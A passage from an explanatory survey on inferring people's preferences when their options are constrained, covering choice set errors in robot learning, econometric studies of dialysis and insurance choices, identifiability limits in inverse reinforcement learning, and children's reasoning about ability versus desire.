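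The exact figures depend on how consistently the man follows his preference. If he always took his preferred route when he could, the odds that he prefers the stairs would reach 10 to 1 on the first day and stay there, because a man who prefers the lift would take the stairs only if the lift were broken, which has a 10% chance. In either case, the observer must have thought of the possibility of a broken lift and must get the 10% from something other than the record of the man's journeys.

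### Guessing what was on offer

Freedman and colleagues use the term "choice set misspecification" for a learner's mistake about which options the person was choosing from. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper could reach either pack, but she notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, so it is the only one she can choose. When she buys it, a robot that assumes she compared both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

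How easily a learner gets a person's options wrong depends on how it collects its data. If a robot shows someone two routes and asks which is better, the choice set is those two routes. If the person demonstrates a route instead, the robot has to infer what else they could have done.

Freedman and colleagues used simulations to test the effects of errors about which options a person has. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a grid of 400 squares, some of them covered in lava, and a simulated robot used the demonstration to infer how bad it is to cross lava and to take each extra step. The robot then planned its own route, which the researchers compared with the one it would have planned with correct information about the person's options. They made this comparison for robots that left out real options, included options the person did not have, or did both.

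For every kind of error, the median loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs usually did not shift far enough to change its route. The largest losses arose when the person and the robot each had options in mind that the other did not, and only the robot thought the best option was possible. These losses were about ten times the largest losses from the most similar kinds of error.

Suppose a commuter who dislikes crowds has to choose between a crowded bus and an even more crowded minibus, and takes the bus. A robot that thinks her options were the bus, a quiet train and a bicycle will see her pick the most crowded one and infer that she likes crowds.

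In another simulation, the robot made a seemingly trivial error about which routes the person was considering. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at a square called the goal, as people naturally would, and the only such route was long and crossed lava. The robot's set of possible routes also included one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so it treated the person as having considered and rejected that route. As a result, it formed badly wrong beliefs about the person's preferences and planned a worse route.

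A robot's errors about which options a person has sometimes do no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that losses and gains cancel out if the person would make the same choice from the options they have as from the options the robot assumes, and the robot is as likely to add options as to leave them out. Swapping the two sets turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one, which happens to push the robot towards the truth. The theorem does not cover a man who would have taken the lift if it had been working, because he would not make the same choice from both sets. It also excludes masked preferences, for the same reason.

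A learner that has to guess which options a person had may do better to assume too few than too many. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) imagines an inexperienced user teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee. Even the user's best attempt spills three quarters of it. A robot that assumes the user could have shown it any movement concludes that the user wanted to spill the coffee. The paper proposes comparing the demonstration only with similar or simpler ones, which deliberately underestimates what the user can do. It also proves that underestimating a person's options has a better worst case than overestimating them.

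The drawback is that the robot learns less from people who really did have alternatives. A cautious observer who left the lift out of the man's choice set would learn nothing from his ten days on the stairs, even if the lift had been working, but would also avoid being 22,000 to 1 sure of something false.

### When the options depend on the person

An observer who knows what was possible on each occasion can infer a preference even when the person rarely gets to act on it. *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a poor graduate student who would rather travel by car but nearly always walks. Counting journeys would suggest that the student prefers walking. The paper's method compares each choice only with the alternatives available at the time, then links the comparisons.

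Suppose that whenever the student could walk or take the bus, she took the bus three times as often. On the few occasions when a grant paid for travel and she could choose between the bus and a car, she took the car twice as often as the bus. The method multiplies the two ratios, which gives a 6 to 1 preference for the car over walking, although she never had a choice between them and made most of her journeys on foot. If no chain of shared options connects two alternatives, the method returns "unknown", which would be the right answer for rum and water on Ruth's island.

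The multiplication is valid only if the ratio between two options stays the same whatever else is available. Li and colleagues also assume that what is possible and what the person wants do not depend on each other. They acknowledge exceptions, such as the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

Recommender systems break this assumption because they try to show people what they will like. The options in an online shop or video service therefore depend on the preferences that a researcher might hope to infer from people's choices. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) demonstrates the problem in widely used datasets and shows that models that ignore how people's options were selected can give biased estimates of preferences.

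Suppose half of a bookshop's customers choose poetry over crime fiction 90% of the time, and the other half do so 10% of the time. If every customer were offered one book of each kind, half of all choices would be poetry. But the shop's recommender has already identified the two groups. It shows the poetry lovers a poetry book and a crime novel, and shows everyone else a crime novel and a cookbook. The shop's records therefore show customers choosing poetry 90% of the time when offered both poetry and crime fiction. An analyst who generalised from this to all the customers would be badly wrong, even though the records list exactly what each customer was shown.

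*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* borrows a remedy from research on cause and effect by using what is known about each chooser. If the bookshop's analyst knew which customers loved poetry, the analyst could correctly apply the nine-to-one result to them alone. The analyst would still have no evidence about the other customers' taste for poetry, because none of them saw any.

For every title the recommender leaves out, those customers are in the same position as the man with the broken lift. A system that counted each unseen book as rejected would conclude that they dislike poetry. It would then keep leaving poetry out, so its records would never contain a sale that contradicted this conclusion.

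### Separating wishes from options

In many markets, economists cannot see which options each person had. Schools turn pupils away, shops run out of stock, and shoppers do not know every brand, so the most popular product may not be the one that most people prefer. Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, ask what it takes to separate people's preferences from the options they had when the data show only what they ended up with.

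Suppose 60% of patients in a town attend its only clinic. Perhaps 60% want to go and the clinic accepts them all, or perhaps everyone wants to go and it accepts only 60%. Attendance alone cannot show which explanation is right. Agarwal and Somaini use two shifters, observed variables that change either the preferences or the options but not both. Distance affects how much a patient wants to attend but, they assume, not whether the clinic accepts her. How busy the clinic is affects whether it accepts her but not how much she wants to go.

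Suppose the share of patients attending varies as follows.

| Where patients live | Clinic quiet | Clinic busy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 60% | 45% |
| Far away | 40% | 32% |

Among nearby patients, attendance falls by 15 percentage points when the clinic is busy. These are people who would attend from nearby but whom the clinic accepts only when it is quiet. Among distant patients, the fall is 8 points. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference of 7 points must be people who would attend only from nearby and whom the clinic accepts only when quiet. The same kind of subtraction sorts everyone who attends under at least one of these conditions:

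| Patients | Accepted even when busy | Accepted only when quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Would attend even from far away | 32% | 8% |
| Would attend only from nearby | 13% | 7% |

Nobody had to ask the patients what they wanted or the clinic whom it had refused. With many distances and levels of crowding, a researcher can draw a much finer version of this table. Agarwal and Somaini prove that the approach also works with many clinics and with any relationship between preferences and acceptance. For example, the people who most want to attend may be the ones the clinic is least keen to accept.

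The remaining 40% of patients never attend. Some may not want to, and the clinic may be unwilling to accept others even when it is quiet. The shifters reveal preferences and options only within the range over which they vary, so if the clinic would always refuse a patient, we cannot tell whether she wants to attend. Similarly, behaviour cannot show how much someone values a state they cannot reach by any course of action.

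If everybody could choose any clinic, variation in distance would be more than enough to work out their preferences. When there may be hidden limits on their choices, distance alone is not enough. Agarwal and Somaini prove that, without a shifter of options, they can always construct a second set of preferences and limits that produces the same attendance at every distance, so we cannot rely on inconsistencies to expose the limits. In the town, a patient whom the clinic refuses ends up elsewhere whether she lives next door or an hour away, so moving her closer reveals nothing about how much she wanted to attend.

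If crowding varies but distance does not, a researcher could see that the clinic turns some patients away when it is busy, but not how far any of them would have travelled to get in. Agarwal and Somaini conclude that both shifters are necessary unless the researcher adds other restrictions, though they formally prove this only for the shifter of options, which here is crowding.

### Kidney dialysis in California

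Agarwal and Somaini applied their method to people who began kidney dialysis in California between 2015 and 2018. The data covered more than 40,000 patients and about 550 facilities. Dialysis usually takes several hours, three times a week, so patients have good reason to want a facility near home. Facilities have about one machine for every five patients and cannot quickly add more.

For a factor that changes which facilities are available to a patient, the researchers compared the number of patients at each facility with the number expected from its own trend. When a facility was fuller than expected, it took longer for the next new patient to start there. When the facilities near a patient's home were unusually full, the patient tended to travel further. Both patterns suggest that full facilities were turning people away.

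Agarwal and Somaini estimate that patients had only a 59.1% chance of being accepted by their first-choice facility. The chance varied widely between facilities, some of which accepted nearly everyone, and it also depended on the patient. For instance, facilities were more likely to accept people with certain kinds of insurance.

When the researchers estimated preferences again as if every patient had got their first choice, the largest facilities looked the most desirable. In their main estimates, a facility's share of patients was also linked to its desirability, but more weakly, because popular facilities fill up and patients have to go to places they like less.

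Ignoring refusals also made patients' tastes look more varied than they were, because a patient whom the local facility had refused seemed to have an unusual liking for a distant one. Agarwal and Somaini measured differences in taste by the extra distance a patient would travel. The standard deviation of these differences was 4.8 miles in a model where every patient could choose freely, and 4.3 miles in one that allowed for refusals.

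Agarwal and Somaini tested a shortcut that still assumes everyone gets their first choice but lets patients dislike crowded facilities. It did little to correct the bias. It still treats a facility's refusal as a matter of the patient's taste, which is a milder form of the original error.

The results depend on whether crowding affects only which facilities are open to patients, and not which ones they prefer. Patients might dislike a crowded facility and avoid it. Agarwal and Somaini reply that fluctuations in crowding are short-lived, with a year-to-year correlation of only 0.06, so they are a poor guide to what a facility will be like during years of treatment. Full facilities may also have made patients wait instead of refusing them. The researchers consider this less likely because a delay of even a few days can be dangerous. Both replies are sensible, but neither is based on a direct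 record of refusals.

The 59.1% figure also depends on more assumptions than the theorem does. The general method would be impractical with so many facilities, so Agarwal and Somaini assumed that the unobserved parts of preference and acceptance were normally distributed, much as the Tobit model does for drivers' speeds. The theorem shows that data of this kind can separate wishes from options in principle, but it does not guarantee the exact percentage.

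### A range from a weaker assumption

Good shifters of options are hard to find. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, do without one and accept a range of possible answers instead of a single one. They studied 111,890 American households that bought car collision insurance. Each policy had a deductible, the part of any damage that the household pays itself, of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. Policies with low deductibles cost more, so a household that chooses one may dislike risk. The choice could also mean that the sales agent mentioned only some of the deductibles, or that the household ruled out the high ones because it had no savings.

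Barseghyan and colleagues assume that every household considered at least three of the five deductibles, without saying which three or why. Each household's options were therefore missing at most two deductibles, so its choice must be one of its three favourites. The choice would be its favourite if it had certainly considered all five, but would show nothing about its preferences if it might have considered only one, just as the man's use of the stairs shows nothing about his when the lift is known to be broken.

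This gives a test for any proposed distribution of attitudes to risk. If 15% of households chose the $200 deductible, then $200 must be among the three favourites of at least 15% of households. The same condition must hold for pairs of deductibles, and for households facing different prices and crash risks. Every distribution that meets all these conditions remains possible.

The results imply that a household with average risk aversion would pay between $62 and $307 on top of the expected loss of $100 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. The data are also consistent with a quarter of households being practically indifferent to risk. An earlier study of deductibles in Israel, which assumed that every customer considered every option, implied an extra payment of $267.

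The width of the range depends little on the number of households. Barseghyan and colleagues also tried two models that specify how households come to consider some deductibles and not others. With the same data, the first gave $115 to $117 and the second gave $211 to $216. These ranges contradict each other, and they are narrow because of assumptions about a process that nobody observed. The first model assumes that all choice sets of a given size are equally likely, and the data ruled it out.

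One pattern in the data is hard to explain if households considered every deductible. Raising the deductible from $100 to $200 saved a household the same amount on its premium as raising it from $200 to $250. Suppose each step saved $30. The first step adds $100 to the cost of a crash, so for a household that cares only about average cost, it is worth taking if the chance of a crash is below 30%. The second adds only $50, so it is worth taking if the chance is below 60%. Whenever $200 is better than $100, then, $250 is better still, so $200 is never the best choice. The same is true for virtually every household at any plausible level of risk aversion. Yet 15.2% of households chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined.

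The households' choices make sense if many households never considered the better alternative. Barseghyan and colleagues calculate that at least 76% of households considered fewer than five deductibles, under the extra assumption that the number a household considers is unrelated to its attitude to risk.

Another explanation is that people saw all the deductibles and made a mistake. The main analysis rules this out by assuming that each household picks the best of the options it considers. Allowing a small amount of randomness in the choices barely changed the range. But when the standard deviation of that randomness reached half the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles, the range extended down to include the possibility that nobody is averse to risk.

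### What each answer depends on

A third approach uses repeated choices. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, studied American households' purchases of breakfast cereal. If a household switches between two cereals and never buys another, those two are probably its choice set, meaning the only cereals it considers. The method needs at least three purchases by each household. It may need many more unless only a few choice sets are possible, since even five cereals can form 31 sets. They found that households' choice sets varied a good deal, and that ignoring this variation biased estimates of how people respond to prices.

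The inference works only if a household's options stay the same between purchases and it has some chance of buying every cereal it considers. The second condition excludes a household that looks at the porridge every week and always decides against it. The same reasoning would suggest that the man on the stairs has no working lift. That is right if the lift is broken, but if he is terrified of lifts and would never use one, an observer who reasons this way mistakes his preference for a limit. An observer who assumes that the lift works may instead mistake a limit for a preference.

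| Method | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tobit model | The observer knows the limit, and preferences follow a normal distribution | A full distribution of preferences, including those beyond the limit |
| Agarwal and Somaini | One variable shifts only preferences and another shifts only options | Preferences and options together, within the range that the shifters cover |
| Aguiar and Kashaev | Each person's options stay fixed, and people sometimes choose every option they consider | The choice sets, and how often people choose each option in them |
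| Barseghyan and colleagues | Households consider at least three options and choose the best of them | A range for attitudes to risk |

None of these sets of assumptions is best for every purpose. Barseghyan and colleagues assume the least about options but a good deal about preferences, including a particular formula for how households weigh risks. Their range is enough to show that the data don't require people to be extremely cautious, but it is much less useful to an insurer that has to set a price. Agarwal and Somaini can give a precise answer about dialysis because patients live at different distances from facilities and the facilities fill up unpredictably. A researcher studying another market may find no such variation.

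According to Barseghyan and colleagues, the most common approach is still to assume that everyone chose from all the options, or from a known subset. They also list studies that collected information about the options. One used regular checks of the stock in vending machines, and others asked people which brands they had heard of or which insurers had given them quotes. This information can be more useful than observing many more choices. Another ten days of the man taking the stairs would not show whether the lift was working, but a maintenance log would, and so would help establish whether his first ten days are strong evidence of what he likes or no evidence at all.

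## What one environment reveals about a reward function

A driver's speed and a household's deductible are single choices, but many choices also affect which options come next. A student may sit through a dull course because it leads to a job, and an observer who ignored the job would conclude that she likes the course. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) deals with this by modelling people as planners who weigh what an action brings now against what it leads to later. But even if that model is right and the observer has unlimited data on behaviour, many reward functions can fit everything a person does in one environment.

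### A model of someone who plans ahead

Ines works at home. At the end of each hour she steps into the corridor and turns left into the kitchen or right into the study. She can go back into the room she just left. A third room is straight ahead, but its door is locked from the corridor. The door opens from the inside, so anyone in the room could leave, but Ines has never been in it.

In IRL, the room Ines is in is the state, s, and the turn she takes is the action, a. The dynamics are the rules that take her to the next state, s′. Here, turning left always leads to the kitchen. The reward r(s, a) is how much she values being in s and doing a. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, describes her patience: reward an hour from now counts β times as much as reward now, and reward two hours from now counts β² times as much. (This is not the β of the stairs example, which measured how reliably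 the man took the better route.)

A planner who usually but not always picks the best action satisfies three equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. It adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, and E takes the average if the next state is uncertain. V(s) is the value of being in s, and its sum runs over the actions available there. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the soft Bellman equation. It is called "soft" because V is a smoothed maximum, which exceeds the value of the best action by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

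*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that two different accounts of human inconsistency lead to these equations. Economists usually assume that passing influences the observer can't see make each option a little better or worse every time. Machine learning researchers often assume that the person values some unpredictability for its own sake. With suitable conventions, both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, so no record of Ines's choices could show whether she has moods or a taste for variety.

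Suppose an hour in the kitchen is worth 2 to Ines and an hour in the study 0, whichever way she turns afterwards. Let β be 0.5, which makes her very impatient but keeps the arithmetic easy. The equations then give a value of 4.63 for the kitchen and 2.63 for the study. After discounting, turning left is worth 2.31 in future reward and turning right 1.31. The difference is 1 whichever room she starts from, so she turns left with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%.

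An observer with a long enough record can see that Ines turned left 73% of the time from either room. The observer wants to infer her reward function from that figure.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

A reward function for the two open rooms has four numbers, one for each turn from each room. Ines's behaviour gives only two, her probability of turning left from the kitchen and from the study. Every row below produces exactly the same 73%.

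| What Ines might be like | Kitchen, turns left | Kitchen, turns right | Study, turns left | Study, turns right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes being in the kitchen | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dislikes being in the study | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Likes turning left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Likes entering the kitchen and hates leaving it | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The ambiguity in the top two rows is familiar from everyday life. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of someone who moves from A to B, perhaps because they like B or because they dislike A.

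One formula generates all four rows. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, which researchers call a potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)].

This is potential shaping. It assigns each room a number, called its potential, then adds the potential of the room Ines is in to her reward and subtracts the discounted potential of the room she moves to. Starting from the first row, a potential of −4 in both rooms gives the second row, −2 in the kitchen and 0 in the study gives the third, and −4 in the kitchen and 0 in the study gives the fourth.

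To see why behaviour stays the same, try the solution Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s). Adding the same number to every action in a state adds that number to the state's value, so V′(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). Putting these into the first equation gives

r′(s, a) + β E[V′(s′)] = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)] + β E[V(s′)] + β E[Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) + Φ(s).

The two terms in Φ(s′) cancel, leaving Q′(s, a), so the guess solves the equation. It is the only solution because β is less than 1. The new policy is exp(Q′ − V′), where Φ(s) also cancels, so it is the same as the old policy.

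Adding up the bonuses and charges along any path Ines might take shows the same thing. Each charge cancels the next hour's bonus, leaving only the potential of the room she started in. Nothing she does can change that amount, so it gives her no reason to act differently.

Kang makes the general point that behaviour shows how actions compare within a state, but not how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward rather than from what follows. In the third row, both rooms have the same value, so Ines has no reason to prefer either turn for where it leads. Someone who plans to be in the kitchen therefore behaves the same way as someone who enjoys turning left and has nothing to plan for.

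The difference matters if the house changes. Suppose builders swap the two rooms, so that turning left now leads to the study. Once Ines knows about the change, she will turn right 73% of the time if she likes being in the kitchen, but will still turn left 73% of the time if she likes turning left.

Economists often pick one reward function by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang's example is a model of bus maintenance in which the cost of replacing an engine is known. If an observer sets Ines's reward for turning right to zero in both rooms, only the third row fits. Kang calls this assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, because for any behaviour of this kind, some reward that satisfies the assumption can reproduce it. But the normalised reward can give wrong predictions in a new environment. If Ines likes the kitchen, it predicts the wrong turn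 after the building work.

In machine learning, researchers sometimes assume instead that reward depends only on the state. That rules out the third and fourth rows and leaves the first two, which differ only by a constant. Adversarial IRL is designed to separate the part of an action's appeal that is reward from the part that is potential. Kang shows that it succeeds under four conditions: the reward depends only on the state, each action's outcome is certain, the states are well enough connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact optimum. The ambiguity returns if any of these conditions fails.

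### The locked room

Suppose the third room is worth either 10 an hour to Ines, perhaps because it has a piano she would love to play, or −10, perhaps because it is full of spiders. The equations for the kitchen and the study contain the values of the rooms she can enter from them, which do not include the third room. Its reward therefore has no effect on her behaviour in the open rooms, however much it changes, which makes this the purest case of masking.

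If the door were open and Ines could enter any room from any other, she would choose each room with probability proportional to exp(β × its hourly worth). The two possibilities would then produce very different behaviour.

| Worth of the third room | Door | Turns left | Turns right | Enters the third room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Locked | 73% | 27% | Never |
| −10 | Locked | 73% | 27% | Never |
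| 10 | Open | 1.8% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| −10 | Open | 73.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% |

If the door were open and the room were worth −10, Ines would still wander in about once every 550 hours. An observer who knew the door was open could learn a lot about the room's worth to her from how rarely she went in, but her absence is no evidence of it when the door is locked.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that this contrast is general. A noisy planner gives every available action some probability, however small, so every situation she could reach will sometimes occur. The situations that never occur therefore depend on the environment and where she starts, not on what she wants.

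They also prove that there are no further ambiguities of this sort for a noisy planner who acts for a fixed number of steps and doesn't discount the future. The dynamics, the starting point and the amount of noise are given, and the reward may vary from step to step. In that setting, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping, by changes to the reward in situations that occur with probability zero, or by both. The result extends earlier theorems from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones.

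The main step is short, and it works for Ines's discounted problem too. By the equations above, the logarithm of her policy is r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)] − V(s). Suppose that another reward, r′, with values V′, gives the same policy wherever she goes. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

0 = r′(s, a) − r(s, a) + β E[V′(s′) − V(s′)] − (V′(s) − V(s)).

If we write Φ for V′ − V and rearrange, we get the formula for potential shaping. The formula must hold for everything Ines sometimes does, and it places no limit on the reward for anything else.

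Kang states a similar theorem in which potential shaping is the only ambiguity. It goes back to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. The two theorems are compatible because Kang's assumes the person's policy is known in every state, including states she never enters. Inside the third room, Ines would nearly always stay if it were worth 10 and nearly always leave if it were worth −10, so someone who knew her policy there could tell which value the room had. A record of her days in the kitchen and the study doesn't show what she would do in the third room.

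Both theorems assume that the observer knows how noisy the person is. Otherwise the observer can't determine the scale of the reward either, since someone who cares twice as much about everything and is twice as noisy behaves the same way. The theorems also assume that the model of how Ines plans is correct. If it isn't, the problems are larger, because the observer can mistake her errors for preferences.

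### A robot with a key

Suppose a household robot has learned a reward function from Ines's record and has a key to the third room. In this model, the robot can unlock the door at little risk, because Ines will use the room if she loves it and will almost always stay out if she hates it.

The robot has a harder problem if it must choose for her. Suppose it has to set up her desk while she is out, and she must then spend the day wherever it puts it. The kitchen is worth 2 an hour. If p is the probability that she would love the third room, that room is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) an hour on average, which is more than 2 only if p is above 60%.

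Her record can't help the robot estimate p, because it would be the same in both cases. Like the doctor who had to decide whether to ration Ruth's rum, the robot will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, whatever rule it uses.

A learning program will probably still assign a reward to the third room. If it is designed to choose small rewards when several values fit the data, for example, it may settle on zero, and the robot will put the desk in the kitchen. A program that assumes people enjoy new places might put the desk in the third room, with the spiders. Both programs would fit Ines's past behaviour perfectly, but each would place the desk according to its programmers' default, not anything it had learned about her.

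### What other environments could show

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who studied IRL with more than one environment, distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not identify a reward function. Representational unidentifiability arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every action in every state doesn't change behaviour in any environment. The two functions represent the same preferences. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment the observer has seen, but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

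Masking is experimental, since a masked trait by definition would affect behaviour in some other environment. Most potential shaping is experimental too. The formula contains the average potential of the next state, so it depends on the dynamics, and a change that cancels out in one house need not cancel out in another. Swapping Ines's rooms would show whether she loves the kitchen or turning left. If an observer could try every arrangement, the only potential shaping they couldn't rule out would be the kind that adds a constant. Some researchers therefore choose new environments to narrow down a person's reward.

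How much behaviour reveals about a reward function depends on the environment, even when it has no locked doors. Suppose someone is walking across a floor of white and grey tiles. If every route crosses exactly one grey tile, the walker's choices reveal nothing about whether they like grey tiles. An unavoidable tile hides this preference just as well as a locked door would, and the ambiguity in this case is potential shaping. If the walker can instead avoid the grey tile by crossing two extra white ones, and does so, the observer learns that they dislike the grey tile more than two extra white ones.

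*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two small grids of white and grey squares. Each colour has the same true reward in both grids, but the squares are arranged differently and the finish is in a different place. Every reward function that fits optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits it in the second, but the second allows others as well. A learner that saw optimal behaviour only in the second grid might therefore adopt a reward function that worked well there and failed in the first.

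The same was true beyond the two hand-picked grids. The researchers also sampled 200 layouts of six squares and worked out which rewards fitted all the optimal behaviour in each. Some layouts left only a very narrow range of possible rewards, while others, typically those with more grey squares, left a much larger one.

Larian and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers other kinds of feedback, such as asking a person which of two routes they prefer. Feedback from an environment can only test differences between routes through it, such as one more grey square and two fewer white ones. If a second environment allows a difference that no combination of routes in the first can reproduce, then some wrong reward function fits even unlimited, perfect feedback from the first environment but not from the second.

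These results come from simulated agents that never make mistakes and whose rewards depend on a few known features. Real people behave less consistently. They also care about more things, so any single environment leaves more of their preferences untested.

### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Ines's record only partially identifies her reward function. For some purposes this doesn't matter, because any reward function that fits the record is good enough.

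Planning in the same environment is the reassuring case. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) brings together two earlier results about noisy planners of the kind described here. If the learner's model of the person is correct, the reward it learns may differ from the true one but ranks all possible policies in the same order, provided that the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. A robot acting for Ines in the house as it is would therefore do equally well with any row of the first table. It could do better than she does by always turning left and never slipping.

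Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can differ in how they value an action's possible outcomes. Suppose Ines takes a walk on days when the chance of rain is one half. The walk could be worth 4 to her in sunshine and nothing in rain, or 2 in either. Its average worth is 2 in both cases, so she behaves the same way. But if rain becomes certain, she has no reason to go out in the first case and as much reason as before in the second.

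Skalse and Abate assume that every state is reachable, which excludes the locked room. While the door stays locked, this exclusion makes no practical difference, because no plan can lead to the room's reward or penalty. Unlocking the door changes the dynamics, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The table below applies this to Ines. In each row, the possible answers come from reward functions that all fit her record perfectly.

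| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How often will she turn left next week? | 73% |
| Which plan would serve her best in the house as it is? | Always turn left |
| How often will she turn left if the rooms are swapped? | 27% if she likes the kitchen, 73% if she likes turning left |
| How often will she enter the third room if it is unlocked? | 98% or 0.2%, or anything in between |
| How often will she turn left if she becomes more patient, with β = 0.9? | 86% if she likes the kitchen, 73% if she likes turning left |
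| How good is her life in the house? | Any level, since adding a constant changes nothing she does |

The house stays the same in the last two rows. More patience makes the kitchen more attractive to someone who has to wait for its rewards, but it makes no difference to someone who enjoys the turn itself.

### When patience changes with the delay

Most work on IRL assumes exponential discounting, in which a constant discount factor reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for each extra step of waiting. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + kt) times as much as the same reward now, where k measures impatience. A short wait then reduces a reward's value much more if it starts now than if it starts next month, so people may change their minds as the wait gets closer.

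Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30, each one step after the last. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Once the person has the membership and is standing in the gym, exercise is no longer worth it:

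−16 + 30/2 = −1.

Such a person's behaviour depends on how they deal with their own inconsistency. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys the membership. An observer therefore has to know both the type of planner and how the person discounts before inferring any reward.

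Even an observer who knows both cannot fully determine the rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of a noisy planner, whether naïve or sophisticated, leaves one free number for each state, as in ordinary potential shaping. The matching rewards no longer have a simple formula, but one can find them by working backwards from the final step. For the naïve gym member, this gives a second person who behaves the same way for quite different reasons.

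| Action | Reward for the first person | Reward for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the results | 30 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 |

The first person wants to be fit but is impatient. The second likes having a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from its results. To both, buying looks 1 unit better than going home, and exercising looks 1 unit worse than going home. If their choices are as noisy as Ines's, each buys a membership 73% of the time and, after buying one, exercises 27% of the time.

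Suppose a coach wants to help the two people follow a consistent plan and so evaluates their rewards with an exponential discount factor of 0.9. Exercise is now worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to the first person, but still −1 to the second. The coach should get the first person onto the treadmill and let the second go home, even though their attendance records are identical.

The same problem can arise with exponential discounting, as it did when Ines became more patient. But an exponential discounter has consistent priorities, so a helper can avoid the problem by adopting that person's discount factor. A hyperbolic discounter wants one thing before joining the gym and another once inside, so adopting that person's discounting doesn't determine which of the two to help with. If the helper switches to exponential discounting instead, as the coach did, the learned reward may lead to the wrong plan.

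Skalse and Abate show that the same is true of nearly every environment that ends within a limited number of steps. Unless the helper discounts the first step of delay exactly as the person does, for every true reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best plan. The theorem doesn't show how plausible the other reward function is. A coach who knew that few people enjoy paying for an unused gym could reasonably guess that a member wanted to be fit, but that knowledge would have to come from something other than the member's attendance.

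## How people judge traits from constrained behaviour

Anyone who watched Ines for a week would probably say that she likes her kitchen, but would be unlikely to think that she enjoys turning left. Researchers often use such everyday judgements to check what a system has inferred about a person. This check works only if the people judging allow for what the person could not do, and psychologists have tested whether they do.

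### Low ability or low desire

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people, from infancy onwards, expect others to choose whatever gives them the greatest reward after subtracting its cost:

utility = reward − cost.

One proposal is that an observer infers from an action the rewards and costs that would explain it. Ability affects the costs, since climbing is harder for a poor climber than for a good one. The proposal is about how people think others decide, so it could be right even if nobody decides that way.

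Suppose a puppet takes cookies from a low box instead of crackers from a high one. If the low box takes no effort to reach, either of these puppets would make that choice.

| What the puppet might be like | Reward from cookies | Reward from crackers | Cost of climbing | Crackers minus climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves crackers but can barely climb | 3 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Climbs easily but prefers cookies | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

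The choice shows only that the crackers were not worth the climb. It doesn't show whether the puppet lacks the ability or the desire.

Observers can infer more about a puppet's abilities when they already know what it likes. In one experiment, children learned that one puppet preferred crackers to cookies and another liked both equally. Both puppets then took cookies from a low box instead of climbing for the crackers. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried. Their reasoning was sound because the puppet that liked both snacks equally would skip the crackers if climbing took any effort at all, while the other would skip them only if the effort outweighed its preference.

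In one experiment, a puppet took crackers when both snacks were equally close, and cookies when the cookies were closer. Five-year-olds concluded that it preferred crackers, so they were not just counting its choices. Even two-year-olds seem to take ability into account. They watched one puppet get a toy to play music on the first try and another manage it only after several tries. When both puppets then refused to help with the toy, the toddlers judged the less capable one to be nicer.

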